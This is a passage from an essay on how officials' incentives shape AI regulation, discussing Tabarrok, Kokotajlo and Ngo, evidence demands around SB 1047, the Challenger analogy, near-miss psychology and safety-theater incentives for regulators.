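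He predicts, consistent with the table, that officials will be too strict about moderate harms and too lenient about enormous ones, but his reasoning is different. The weak point in his argument is the comparison with companies. When a commenter objected that companies care only about the next quarter's profit, Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer doesn't exhaust his soil in his last season because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician at the end of her final term has nothing to sell.

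That works for damage to the farmer's own land, but not for damage to other people that exceeds what the farm is worth. A disaster that cost the world $10 trillion could cost Anthropic's shareholders at most about a tenth of that, based on the company's June 2026 valuation. So a company's penalty has an upper limit, as the official's does, and unlike the official, the company profits from the release.

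Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know how often it goes wrong. They argue that "we have to try" because a world without rules for the most powerful AI would be in even more danger. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, distrusts arguments of that form. He thinks the controls favored by people nearly certain of doom could cause a catastrophe, either by enabling totalitarian government or by handing the technology to officials worse than companies at making AI safe.

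Kokotajlo answered that the same reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who is likely to die without it. He also said that he did not want more regulation in general, and that he had long thought companies would probably capture the regulator. His minimum proposal is that companies tell the public what their internal systems can do and publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals and limits. His most ambitious proposal is a single United Nations project for building such AI.

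Ngo's objection is strong against the second proposal but weak against the first, because a reporting rule gives officials no control over the technology. Tabarrok's doubts about governments also apply less to a reporting rule, since outsiders could read the reports even if officials ignored them.

Events since 2024 have partly supported Tabarrok. The White House program left out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. But he also wrote that no government would seriously consider rules against AI that acts on its own against human interests. That now looks too pessimistic, since the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover even models used only inside a company.

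### Demands for evidence

Officials can also neglect the risk of a catastrophe by asking for proof that would exist only after it happened. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on extreme harms from the largest models. Members of Congress who opposed it wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence.

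Casper and colleagues compare this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it broke apart in 1986. The successful flights made it easier to ignore warnings, but they were weak evidence of safety, because a craft with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight has about a 39% chance of surviving nine. A good record is even weaker evidence when the disaster is rarer. If each new AI model carried a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, there would be a 99% chance of 100 releases passing without one.

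The demand for evidence before restricting AI models has also been compared with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This shows that an industry can misuse the demand, but not that the demand is wrong. Without it, a regulator could block anything. By 1965 there was also already strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the evidence for an AI catastrophe is still mostly indirect.

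One proposal is to separate rules that limit what companies may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how companies work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Too little evidence can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but it makes the second kind more urgent because those rules would produce evidence. The proposal lists 15 such measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Without these duties, companies have a reason not to look for dangers, and lawyers commonly advise employees not to put dangers in writing, where an opposing lawyer could find them.

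California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with some of these measures without a catastrophe forcing them to. That is evidence against the view that legislators act only after deaths, at least when the rules cost little to follow.

Under drug-style approval, doubt alone can keep a product off the market, so a lack of evidence favors restriction. An "FDA for AI" might therefore be cautious about unprecedented disasters even if its officials hardly thought about them, as long as the required tests covered the right dangers.

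### Vivid warnings and near misses

Officials sometimes act against disasters that have never happened. Alarm over Mythos spread through the Trump administration without any known attack. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the new date, and the feared breakdown never came. Some of that spending probably prevented trouble, but some was probably unnecessary, since countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

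*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short fictional warnings, includes a story in which a hit film that ends with an AI killing everyone on Earth frightens American politicians into shutting down the country's AI companies. The researchers move abroad, and within a few years the danger returns in countries that care less about safety.

Fear of blame alone would not produce that result. A public warning makes an official more likely to lose her job if she ignores it, but the penalty can't be larger than that. In the table, the official already expects the full penalty and still accepts a 9% chance of a million deaths. A frightening story makes her too cautious mainly by raising her estimate of the danger. If the true chance of disaster is one in 100,000 and the film convinces her that it is one in five, she will refuse a product that society should accept. An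 independent estimate of the risk would help correct that mistake, but it would do little to change the decision of an official who already knew the risk and accepted it.

Near misses do not always make people more cautious. In a 2008 study, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly as they would after an ordinary success, and far higher than after a failure. Later work with Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as one that didn't happen. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA had kept flying shuttles after near misses in which hot gas damaged the booster seals.

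The same could happen with AI. If a model helped someone plan an attack that then failed, officials might treat the failure as a narrow escape or as proof that the safeguards worked, and the developer would have a strong incentive to encourage the second view.

Officials who take an unprecedented danger seriously may still choose precautions for their appearance. Wiener's list of risks includes the chance that astronauts might bring back dangerous microbes. NASA kept the first men on the moon in quarantine until three weeks after they had left it, and showed the quarantine on television, so the public could see it being careful. But divers had opened the capsule in the Pacific, so any microbes could have escaped before the quarantine began.

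An AI regulator would face a similar temptation. In one of the fictional warnings, a manager orders a safety specialist to stop investigating a model's dangerous abilities and instead fix the model's trouble recognizing people with facial tattoos, because the regulator requires that fix before launch. The incentive is realistic, because a regulator can easily check a list of known faults and show Congress the results, but would find it much harder to show that somebody looked for an unknown danger and did not find one.
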